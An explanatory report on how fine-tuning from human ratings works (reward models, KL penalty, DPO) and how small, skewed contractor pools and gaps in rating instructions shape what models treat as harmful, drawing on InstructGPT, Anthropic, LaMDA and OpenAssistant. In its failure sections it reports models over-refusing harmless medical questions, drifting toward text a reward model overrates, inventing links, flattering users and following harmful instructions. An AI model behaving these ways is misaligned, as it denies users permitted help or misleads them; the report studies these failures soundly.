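# How fine-tuning on human ratings fails when a small group of contractors defines harm

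## How contractors' ratings become a model's behaviour

Fine-tuning on human ratings is one stage in making AI chat assistants. A language model first learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. At this stage it may continue a question instead of answering it, and it reproduces unsafe passages from the text as well as safe ones. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Some of this data consists of judgements by raters, people the developer pays or recruits to compare the model's answers. Research papers also call them labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. The raters who contribute to one training dataset are its rater pool. Many raters work on contract for companies that sell such data.

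The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers turned to it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, let alone a harmless one, but most people can compare two answers and pick the better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised up to September 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks, such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. A computer can't check most questions of harm that way, so the model depends on human judgement, and it matters a good deal who does the judging.

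### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. Developers usually teach a model to answer by following *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. They first fine-tune the model on answers that people have written, so that it replies as an assistant would. The rest of this section starts from this fine-tuned model.

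The starting model then writes, say, four answers to the paracetamol question. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. One answer gives the daily limit and warns that many cold remedies contain the same drug. Another gives only the limit. A third declines to answer and tells the user to see a doctor, and the last states a dangerously high limit.

A rater reads all four and ranks them under rating instructions, the written guidance on what to reward and what to mark down. Our rater puts the full answer first, then the bare number, then the refusal, then the dangerous error. This ranking gives six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The rater is not the person who asked, and has to guess from a line of text what that person wanted. The rater judges only what is on the screen. As Lambert points out, the winning answer only has to beat the alternatives, so it may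 not be correct. If all four answers leave out the same warning, no ranking of them can reward the warning.

Much of what the rater thought is lost before training begins. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale with as many as eight steps, but then keep only which answer they preferred. The training data usually omits the rater's reasons too. If a rater prefers the bare number to the refusal, the data is the same whether the rater found the refusal useless or slightly curt.

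Next comes the reward model, a second model that learns from the pairs to predict which answer raters would prefer. Developers commonly build it from a copy of the language model, altered so that it puts out a single number, the reward, for any question and answer. The link between rewards and choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

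Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on A's reward minus B's, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change it. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%.

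Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. If it gave the full paracetamol answer an 88% chance of being chosen over the bare number, the error is about 0.13 if the rater chose the full answer and about 2.1 if the rater chose the bare number. In the second case, training would adjust the two rewards to better match the rater's choice. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has read. It is built to do this because people could never read everything the language model writes in training, but it also spreads the raters' habits to questions they never saw.

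The formula has one reward per answer and no place for the identity of the rater. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain that the standard theory assumes feedback comes from a single human with a single set of desires, plus random noise. They add that this is unrealistic in several respects. When two raters rank the paracetamol answers differently because one has nursed a patient through an overdose, the standard reward model can only treat the difference as noise.

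In the last step the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater takes part. Left unchecked, the language model would drift towards text that the reward model happens to overrate, and Lambert lists some of the results: repeated phrases, sudden changes of language, tidy reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

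training score of A = r(A) − β × log( p(A) / p₀(A) )

In this expression, p(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, p₀(A) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely and β is 0.1, the answer's reward falls by about 0.46, which is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 100. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm of p(A)/p₀(A) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

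This trade-off between reward and drift has an exact solution. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r(A)/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes the bare number twice as often as the full answer. If the two have equal rewards, it will still do so after training. If the full answer scores 1 point higher and β is 0.5, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of about 7.4, and it becomes nearly four times as common as the bare number. Real training only approximates this solution, but it helps explain why the starting model's habits survive when two answers are rated equally, and why a low β can turn a modest difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. This amplification matters most when raters are divided.

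Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the exact solution so that the pairs train the language model directly. The model still learns from the raters' choices.

Ratings can also be used to build a filter. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe one for Google's family of dialogue models of the same name. Raters marked answers against a list of safety objectives, and an answer counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of three raters found no violation. The developers fine-tuned the model to predict these labels, so that it could act as a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. LaMDA then wrote several candidate answers, dropped any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest for quality. Such a filter drops a paracetamol answer that falls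 just below the threshold, however useful it is, whereas a reward model could weigh its usefulness against its risk.

Language models called AI graders now score some answers in place of human raters. Lambert reports that leading developers still regard human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and that the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is not public. Human choices still shape an AI grader's scores, because somebody has to train the grader or write the rules it applies.

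### Where people decide what counts as harm

The developer's staff normally write the rating instructions and agree on them with the data company, if there is one. According to Lambert, these documents are intricate, with many corner cases and priorities. For the paracetamol question, the instructions determine, explicitly or by omission, whether a refusal should rank above a bare number. If they mention self-harm, the rater will look at the question differently. If they don't cover medicines at all, the rater relies on general advice about being helpful and on personal experience.

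Hiring raters is a separate decision, often made by a data company or freelance platform that draws applicants from certain countries and age groups. A screening test then removes some of them. Casper and colleagues treat the selection of raters as one source of bias and the choice of instructions as "a second layer of arbitrary choice". The two can reinforce each other. If the test admits applicants who agree with the developer's researchers, the raters will tend to share the researchers' blind spots as well as their good sense, and will be less likely to object to what the instructions leave out.

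Next, a person or scheduling software assigns each item to one or more raters. The paracetamol question may go to a pharmacist or to whoever is free. If only one person rates it, that person's ranking is the only human opinion recorded on the question. Scheduling also determines how evenly the work is spread, and a handful of full-time raters can do most of the rating even in a large pool.

### Five ways in which the ratings can fail

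A coverage gap is a harm that the instructions don't mention and the raters don't know about, so no rating reflects it. Suppose the instructions tell raters to check the daily limit, but none of the raters knows that people with liver disease may need a lower one, and an answer that omits this wins its comparison. The exact solution above shows that this failure persists because the ratings don't penalise the omission, and the answer is judged on its other merits.

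Recruitment bias is a systematic difference between the pool's judgements and those of the people who use the model or are affected by it. Healthy raters in their twenties, for example, might prefer short, breezy dosing advice that older patients on several medicines would consider unsafe. These raters may be careful and honest and agree almost perfectly, so high agreement within a pool does not rule out recruitment bias.

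Concentration occurs when a few raters supply most of the ratings. For example, if five people in a pool of a hundred produce three-quarters of the comparisons and personally dislike medical disclaimers, the model learns to avoid such disclaimers. Unlike recruitment bias, concentration can occur even when the pool as a whole is a fair sample of users.

Lost disagreement occurs when raters disagree about an answer but the dataset keeps only one label, so the model is trained without any record of the disagreement. For example, two raters accept an answer about doses for a child, a third objects strongly, and the answer is recorded as "safe". A developer who collects only one rating per item loses the disagreement even earlier, since the raters who would have objected never see the answer.

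Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a parent the correct dose of a child's fever medicine because raters had marked down answers about overdoses. Each of those ratings may have been reasonable, but the reward model generalised too broadly from them about what is harmful, perhaps because the raters saw many dangerous questions about medicines and few ordinary ones.

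Fixing one of these failures can leave another in place, so it helps to distinguish them. Hiring two hundred more raters through the same agency may end concentration without correcting recruitment bias. Collecting five ratings per item will not close a coverage gap if all five raters miss the same harm, and disagreement will still be lost if the developer keeps only the majority verdict.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

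Developers' own publications are the main source on who did the rating and how the work was organised, but a description of the raters alone cannot establish how their ratings affected the model. Where developers have released their rating instructions, readers can see which harms raters were told to look for, but not how they applied the guidance. Researchers can prove mathematically what a training method will do with a given set of ratings, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

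Studies in which many people rate the same answers measure disagreement directly, but they do not train models on the ratings. To test whether changing the raters changes a model, researchers have to train models on different people's ratings and compare the results, ideally using judgements from people whose ratings were not used in training. Audits of datasets and released models are closer to the products people use, but it is hard to trace causes in them because the original training text, the instructions and the raters all affect the same model. Trials of written rules, AI graders and public input can test whether another source of judgement works better, at least for the harms the researchers thought to measure.

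## What developers have disclosed about their raters

Papers from 2022 and 2023 describe four rater pools in enough detail to compare them. OpenAI's raters trained InstructGPT, Anthropic's trained an early assistant, Google's trained LaMDA, and volunteers around the world built OpenAssistant Conversations, a free dataset. The evidence here about the much larger workforce of 2026 comes from leaked documents and from contractors who spoke to reporters anonymously.

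### How many people did the work

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, some through the freelance platform Upwork and some through Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They wrote example answers, ranked the model's answers, and did the main evaluations of the finished model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers explain that they kept the team small because they could communicate more closely with a few people who did the job full-time. The researchers answered raters' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. This probably cleared up a lot of confusion, but it also spread the researchers' view of hard cases through the whole team.

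To save money, OpenAI gave most of the comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to only one contractor each.

A headcount of 40 doesn't show how evenly the contractors shared the work, but Anthropic has published figures on this for its own raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company recruited workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and that roughly 20 of them supplied about 80% of the data, or about 4% each. If that share held for the 44,000 or so comparisons about harm, each of the 20 decided about 1,760 of them on average.

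Anthropic's researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. A crowd's judgment is reliable when many people judge independently and their errors cancel out. Individual mistakes can cancel out among twenty people, but if eight of them share an attitude, such as that crude jokes are harmless, about a third of the data will reflect it.

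The same workers also decided what to ask. In the harm task, each of them chatted with the model, tried to provoke a bad answer, and picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn. Their conversations were unlikely to cover harms that none of them had thought of. OpenAI instead took most of its prompts from customers, who were a larger group but not a cross-section of the public. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so it skewed towards those employees' networks.

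Google's pool was larger. Thoppilan and colleagues report that 116 people judged the safety of LaMDA's answers, with three people rating each answer. They labelled 48,348 answers, which makes about 145,000 judgments, or about 1,250 per person if the work was split evenly.

OpenAssistant had over 13,500 volunteers, far more people than any of these. Even so, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and they warn that these users' values and interests are probably overrepresented. The project encouraged heavy use by awarding points for each task and ranking volunteers on daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards.

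### How developers chose their raters

OpenAI selected its contractors with a four-part test. The researchers wanted people who would notice harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they tried to measure that sensitivity directly.

The researchers collected prompts and answers and marked as sensitive any that could cause strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political text. Applicants marked the same items, and the researchers measured how often the two sets of marks agreed. Next, applicants ranked sets of answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. The researchers also graded, from 1 to 7, applicants' replies to a few sensitive prompts that called for some tact. Lastly, applicants named the topics and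 cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own marks and rankings, and a grade of 6 for the written replies. They treated these as soft cutoffs and used their judgement to make the final choice.

Such a test can turn away honest people who have a different idea of harm. Suppose it contains 100 items and the researchers have marked 40 as sensitive. A devout applicant marks the same 40 and also 30 jokes about religion that the researchers thought innocent. She agrees with them on 70 items and misses the cutoff. An applicant who is used to rough political talk marks only 10 of the 40 and also scores 70. Someone who wasn't paying attention and got 30 items wrong at random gets the same score, though only this applicant is a bad rater. Defining "sensitive" by strong negative feelings makes the problem worse,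 because those feelings differ from person to person and the answer key recorded the researchers' own.

There is still a reasonable case for the test, because anyone who recruits online has to weed out people who click at random, and comparing applicants' answers with a key is an easy way to do it. A cutoff of 75% leaves room to disagree on one item in four. The researchers asked about topics and cultural groups to build a team that could together recognise many kinds of offensive speech. But applicants had to do well on all four parts, so this question could only add variety among people who already agreed with the researchers most of the time. It also relied on applicants' own opinion of what they could recognise.

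OpenAI's researchers write that they aligned the model to their raters' preferences and also to their own, because they wrote the rating instructions and settled the edge cases. They do not claim that raters, researchers or customers are the right people to decide how the model should behave. They also hired a second group of raters, without the screening test, to check whether people outside the first group liked the finished model. This report describes that experiment below, with the other training experiments.

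Anthropic did not select raters for agreement. Its researchers, Bai and colleagues, conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They read samples of the most prolific workers' conversations and kept a list of those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. The company largely let workers decide what counted as harmful, so a rater with unusual views about harm could stay in the pool if he or she wrote well.

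Two smaller decisions may have narrowed Anthropic's pool further. The company had tried workers from other countries, but spot checks suggested that their data was considerably worse, and it did not study this systematically. It also warned workers that the harm task could expose them to upsetting material and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. This may have left judgements about harm to the people least upset by such material.

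Google checked its raters' work against a reference set of 100 conversations judged by four experts in fairness, user experience and machine learning. As at OpenAI, a few professionals set the standard for everyone else, but Google's experts had to match each verdict to one of the written safety objectives and could not rely on their feelings alone.

### Who the raters were

OpenAI and Google both surveyed the people who worked on their data. At Google, one group, which included Google employees, talked to LaMDA to produce answers, and a different group rated them.

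| | InstructGPT raters | LaMDA safety raters | LaMDA conversation writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 replies from about 40 | 116 | 106 volunteers, 20 paid workers |
| Men | 50% | 53% | 60% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 45% | 62% |
| 65 or over | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 77% | 91% |
| White | 32% | 41% | 62% |
| Black | 11% | 27% | 13% |

The InstructGPT percentages come from a voluntary survey that more than half of the team did not answer. Of those who did, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American, or four, four and three people, so one contractor more or less would noticeably change the percentages. The published list of ethnicities also has no entry for South Asians, so the Bangladeshis presumably put themselves among the 53% who chose "Southeast Asian". The survey does establish that a good part of the team was young and highly educated, and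 that none of the people who replied was over 64. OpenAI's researchers accept that the team was "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

LaMDA's safety raters were a more varied group, though all of them lived in the United States. Google tried to recruit a representative set of people, but a third of the raters were between 25 and 34, and Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that the pool may not reflect the system's users. They add that the safety objectives suit American society and would need more work elsewhere.

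The people who wrote the conversations with LaMDA were more often male, white and young than the raters, and 56% of them were between 25 and 34. They decided which subjects came up. An older rater might well have spotted bad advice about pensions or dementia, but only if a writer had asked about those subjects. Thoppilan and colleagues noticed a related weakness when participants tried to provoke the model, as most found the common problems but missed the rarer ones. A diverse panel of raters can reduce recruitment bias in the verdicts, but the ratings can still miss subjects that the writers didn't raise.

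OpenAssistant, which anyone could join, is a useful test of whether open recruitment produces a diverse group of raters. Its volunteers wrote in 35 languages, but 89.1% of those who answered the project's survey identified as male, and their median age was 26. Volunteers came from the places where people had heard of the project, which grew out of the English-speaking open-source machine learning community. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large number of Spanish messages to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish machine learning.

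These figures come from 270 replies, about 2% of the volunteers. The organisers advertised the survey on their channel on Discord, a chat service, and Kilcher and colleagues point out that this favoured people who were active at the time. But active volunteers also supplied most of the dataset, so the survey may describe the people whose opinions a model would learn from fairly well, even if it describes the full group of 13,500 poorly.

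### How often they agreed

OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after a screening test that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. When each comparison has only one rating, a different rater would have reversed roughly 27 verdicts in every 100, and most of the records would not show which ones.

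The researchers suggest that collecting several ratings per item would help find the cases where their contractors disagreed, and that training on the average preference may be wrong in such cases. For instance, if a text affects a minority group, a developer might want to give more weight to raters from that group. To do so, the developer would need to have such raters, know who they are, and show them the text.

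At Anthropic, researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons, a rate Bai and colleagues call poor. This figure measures agreement between raters and company staff, whereas OpenAI's 73% measures agreement among raters, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's raters were worse. Anthropic had never asked its raters to think like the staff, and Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was unlucky.

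Anthropic's largest reward model, which was trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This suggests that part of the disagreement came from inconsistency in the workers' choices, because a model trained on many people's choices smooths out some of their individual lapses. The rest may have been real differences about harm and helpfulness, but a single agreement rate cannot separate the two.

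More agreement among the workers would not have fixed some of their mistakes. They often preferred answers with web links that did not work, because Anthropic did not expect them to check facts much. A model trained on such choices can learn to invent links.

Anthropic also left out every comparison in which a worker chose the weakest setting for strength of preference. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it meant the reward model was trained on few of the cases in which raters could barely decide.

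Google was better placed to study disagreement because it had three verdicts on every answer. Thoppilan and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not examine patterns of disagreement, and they plan to account for disagreements that stem from social and cultural values. OpenAssistant also collected several rankings for each set of replies and merged them into one with a voting rule.

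### Contractors in 2026

OpenAI's contractor workforce is now much larger. Some projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the technology news site 404 Media that also draws on interviews with contractors. Two of the people interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that hires contractors to train AI models. Mercor has a reported workforce of 30,000, according to Vermes in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*.

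Ten thousand people can bring a wider range of experience to the work than 40, but a few of them may do much of it, as at OpenAssistant. Close contact with them is also harder to maintain at this scale. Vermes describes a woman with a doctorate who took a job through Mercor at $55 an hour and learned two weeks after her first project that the contract was ending. Hers is only one case, but her job was very different from one on the small full-time team that OpenAI's researchers valued in 2022.

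These contractors do not necessarily decide what counts as harm. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of them read real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, a contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers. The contractors assess the quality of answers, and this work is separate from OpenAI's safety reviews, such as those of users who appear to be planning violence. If a task raises a possible safety concern, the contractor has to pass it on. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

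Judgments about quality and harm can overlap, though. Project Lily's contractors teach ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them) and not to present itself as human. Several lawsuits partly blame users' suicides on the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o. A contractor who marks down a fawning reply may be thinking only of its tone, but such a reply could endanger someone in a crisis.

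The contractors are better informed in one respect than InstructGPT's raters, who could not see the context in which customers would use an answer. The contractors' rating screen sometimes includes a summary of the user's earlier chats and even where the user may live. This reduces guesswork about what the user wants, but it also considerably reduces the user's privacy.

The contractors' own use of AI may be a bigger problem. The companies forbid it, and workers told Cox that people lose their jobs over it all the time. One contractor admitted to it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Other contractors check the work for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspicious speed, and are instructed not to trust detection software. These checkers also may not use AI translation or the writing aid Grammarly, which could make the job harder for people whose first language is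 not English.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often raters ask a chatbot which answer is better, and a few interviews cannot settle it. If a thousand raters all asked the same chatbot, their ratings would show high agreement but reflect something close to one opinion. A count of the raters would hide this concentration.

Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of other people were also rating. Simple arithmetic supports this doubt. Suppose that 90% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If one rater in ten chooses at random, A's share drops to 86%, and if one in ten always picks B, it drops to 81%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in reward shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.8 or 1.45, and A stays ahead. The doubt is less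 justified when only one person rates each comparison, because no other ratings offset a saboteur's choice on that item. It would be wrong altogether in a pool like Anthropic's in 2022, where one busy worker could supply 4% of the data.

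## What rating instructions leave out

A careful rater who never consults a chatbot can still approve a harmful answer if the developer's instructions emphasize something else. Google and OpenAI have published some of the rules behind their early safety ratings, so readers can test them on difficult cases. OpenAI's researchers have also described several times when their instructions led to ratings or models they did not want.

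### A rule against shocking content

Google's researchers wrote 22 safety rules for LaMDA and grouped them under three aims: avoiding risks of harm, unjust treatment of people, and misinformation. One rule forbids "violent or gory content that's primarily intended to be shocking, sensational, or gratuitous". If someone asks about a road accident and the model replies with a lurid description of the bodies, most raters will recognise at once that this breaks the rule.

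Many harmful answers, however, aren't shocking. A model might tell a parent to give a child too much medicine, and a rater who doesn't know the right dose would see only a tidy, reassuring paragraph. It might help a landlord write a courteous letter that turns away applicants of a certain ethnicity by claiming the flat is already taken. A lonely user might also talk to the model every night for months and gradually stop seeing friends, even though every reply was kind and sensible.

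Other answers are shocking but harmless, or even useful. A history student may need a soldier's testimony about a massacre. Someone treating a deep wound far from a hospital needs to know what infected flesh looks and smells like. A survivor of an assault may want help writing a plain account of it. Google's rule should allow all of these, because none is primarily intended to shock. But raters have to infer the intention from a few lines of conversation, and it isn't obvious whose intention counts when a program wrote the text. A hurried rater may mark an answer as harmful just because it is graphic.

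Some invented figures show what happens when raters treat shock as a sign of harm. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, divided as follows:

| | Shocking | Not shocking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

Raters who mark down only shocking answers catch 40% of the harmful ones. Of the 85 answers they mark down, 45 (53%) are harmless. If training then removes every shocking answer, the new model will get a perfect score on a test that uses the same rule, even though 60 of the remaining 915 answers (6.6%) are still harmful.

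Rating instructions that penalize disturbing content but don't mention accuracy can make a model worse if the developer trains on comparisons. For example, a rater might have to choose between a calm answer that gives the wrong dose and a correct one that describes liver failure in unpleasant detail. A rater following these instructions would prefer the answer with the wrong dose, and training would then make such answers more common.

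### What the other rules cover

Besides the shock rule, raters at Google had a rule covering advice about medical issues and drugs, so a rater should mark down the wrong dose. But this rule doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, and a strict rater would mark down the right dose too. The rule fills a gap in coverage but causes over-refusal. That may have been a reasonable choice for a model of its time, because Thoppilan and colleagues found that known sources supported only 73.2% of the LaMDA answers that made claims about the outside world.

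The landlord's letter is a harder case. Google's second aim is to avoid unjust impacts on people, particularly on grounds such as ethnicity, and a rater who considers it should mark the letter down. But the eight examples listed under it mostly concern hateful or insulting language, such as slurs and claims that one group is inferior. The only one that mentions discrimination is about people who justify it by claiming superiority. A polite letter about a flat contains nothing like this. Examples help raters understand an abstract rule, but raters also learn from them what a violation usually looks like, and a rater who has learned to look for hatred may miss discrimination in a courteous tone.

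None of the 22 rules mentions emotional dependence. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not capture delayed harms of this kind and suggest future research on whether LaMDA could manipulate users or exploit their trust. A new rule would not be enough, because raters saw conversations of only five to ten exchanges, and somebody would have to follow the same user for weeks to notice growing dependence.

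Raters who read one answer at a time also miss harms that appear only across many answers. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely refers to women as chief executives when it talks about management. A single answer about a male executive breaks no rule, so a rater would be wrong to mark it down. The bias shows only when someone counts the men and women in hundreds of answers.

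Google's researchers wrote the rules for American society, so some of the rules don't suit other countries. One forbids content that promotes or condones potentially harmful regulated goods, including alcohol. Read strictly, it would stop a model from recommending a wine with dinner, which many people in France would find absurd. Raters in a country that bans alcohol might want a much stricter rule.

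The final label also left out how severe a violation was. An answer failed the safety test if it broke any of the objectives, so one containing a gratuitous swear word could receive the same score as one suggesting a fatal dose. Thoppilan and colleagues list this coarse scale among their paper's limitations.

Two of LaMDA's published answers show how a model can become more polite without becoming clearly safer. A user asked whether it was all right to have sex with someone after giving them drugs. Before fine-tuning, the model swore at the user. Afterwards, it replied that it depended on the jurisdiction and the facts, though the answer was almost certainly no. The second reply is calmer, but it suggests the act might be legal somewhere. Another user wrote about feeling depressed. The original model suggested distractions, then calling a friend, and then seeing a psychiatrist. The fine-tuned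 model recommended watching stand-up comedy to forget about it. Many other answers in the same tables are plain improvements, such as telling a child to report a teacher's abuse.

### Judging harm without knowing the use

Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's researchers had raters mark whether each answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped this broad label because it required too much speculation about what people would do with the answers. An insulting paragraph can hurt someone who is chatting with the model but help a programmer build a filter for insults, and the raters could not see which use the customer had in mind.

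The researchers turned to narrower yes-or-no questions, asking raters whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These questions are easier to answer, but some of them still mix shock with harm. A rater asked about violent content would mark a soldier's testimony but not a wrong dose. The question about harmful advice covers the wrong dose, but only if the rater recognises it. Most of these features appeared too rarely in customers' data for the researchers to find statistically significant differences between models.

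OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while they were producing training data. In the final evaluations, raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about", as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains. The reward model learned only from the training ratings. In the example of the landlord's letter, a rater should have ranked the best-written letter first during training, because it did what the user asked, but below a refusal in the final evaluation.

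The researchers did this because training a model to refuse would have required them to decide which requests deserved a refusal, and the right answer varies from one application to another. They also worried that the model would start refusing innocent requests. But they think InstructGPT's greatest limitation is perhaps that it usually follows the user's instruction even when this could cause real harm. The order of priorities probably contributed to this, though nobody trained a second model with the order reversed to measure how much.

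The rules for the final evaluations, which OpenAI published in part, are more detailed. Raters could still prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law, therapy or loans. For difficult choices, they were also asked to consider which answer was more likely to harm the people most affected by the task in the real world, and which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. These two questions conflict in the case of the landlord's letter, because the rejected tenants are the people most affected but the landlord is the customer. A rater who imagines being the customer will tend to see the matter as the landlord does.

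### When raters follow the instructions

Some failures occur even though raters do what the developer asked. For example, InstructGPT sometimes gave hedged answers to simple questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model's answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. The answer listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin before mentioning that the pumpkin might break.

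OpenAI's researchers suspect that their model hedges too much partly because they told raters to reward epistemic humility, which means being honest about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have preferred hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to score them highly. This instruction helps when the evidence is uncertain. But if someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, the model should say no, and listing possible factors could be dangerous.

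This explanation remains a suspicion, because the researchers did not compare models trained under different instructions. If it is right, the failure occurred even though the instructions covered the subject and the raters followed them, because training extended the habit to questions with little uncertainty.

InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The evaluation instructions cover this kind of mistake, using the example of a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A good answer points out that she didn't. The researchers think the model failed because its training data contained few questions with false premises. Even a well-worded rule can't affect the ratings until raters see a case it applies to.

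### When raters fill the gaps themselves

When the instructions leave a question open, raters have to rely on their own experience. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which raters ranked possible answers to requests about self-harm. Some of them favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline. That number might help an American user, but it would not help someone in Portugal or Kenya.

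Mu and colleagues attribute such choices to underspecified instructions, which may leave raters to rely on personal biases. The rater pool probably mattered too, since raters living outside the United States would be more likely to notice the problem. OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT had already asked raters to be sensitive to international users, explaining that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" need not be the American one. The later experiment had its own instructions, but even a rater who understood the point about football could fail to consider where a phone number works.

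Researchers at Google have collected much more evidence on what raters add to their instructions. For *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 raters to judge 1,000 AI-generated images made from prompts designed to provoke unsafe pictures. Each rater saw about 50 images with their prompts, marked whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, and scored how harmful it was. The raters could also explain their ratings, and they left 5,372 comments.

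The instructions did not mention image quality, yet some raters treated technical flaws as signs of harm. One took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain". Another said a different image was not harmful at all and that the man's face was just a bit distorted. One rater called an image scary because most people would assume its red paint was blood. Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent images, but the second-largest number concerned images that raters considered harmless. Raters can therefore find an image frightening and still judge it harmless, but an instruction about shocking content would not encourage them to distinguish fear from harm.

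Wang and colleagues also found that nudity tended to outweigh stereotypes and violence in raters' comments. They suggest this is because nudity is usually either present or absent, whereas a stereotype is a matter of degree. If a picture is both sexual and demeaning to an ethnic group, raters may flag only the nudity. A model trained on these ratings would learn little about the stereotype.

Instructions also often leave open whose harm raters should consider. In this study, raters scored harm to themselves and harm to others separately, and every ethnic and gender group gave higher average scores for harm to others. If a developer asks only whether an image is harmful, some raters may judge whether it would harm them, while others judge whether it would harm the public. Their ratings will differ even if they agree about the image.

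These comments show what raters can read into a task, but they are a poor guide to how often they do. A third of the raters left no comments, while 90 raters left more than 20 each, at least 35% of the total. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to look for moral reasoning, which it found in 24.4% of the comments but not in the instructions. That percentage is rough because, in a test on other people's writing, the same method found only 19% to 42% of the passages that trained readers had linked to each moral theme. All the raters worked on the same task, so the study cannot show how different instructions would have changed their ratings.

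### Whether longer instructions would help

A developer can add a rule for each of these cases, and sometimes this works well. Mu and colleagues describe a policy that separates requests to produce harmful material from requests to classify, translate or summarise it. Under this policy, the model should answer a question about a historical atrocity and help a novelist whose character commits suicide. Raters who followed it would no longer mark down many of the shocking but harmless answers. But the policy is a simplified example and covers only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so a rater who applied only its categories would have no reason to mark down a wrong dose.

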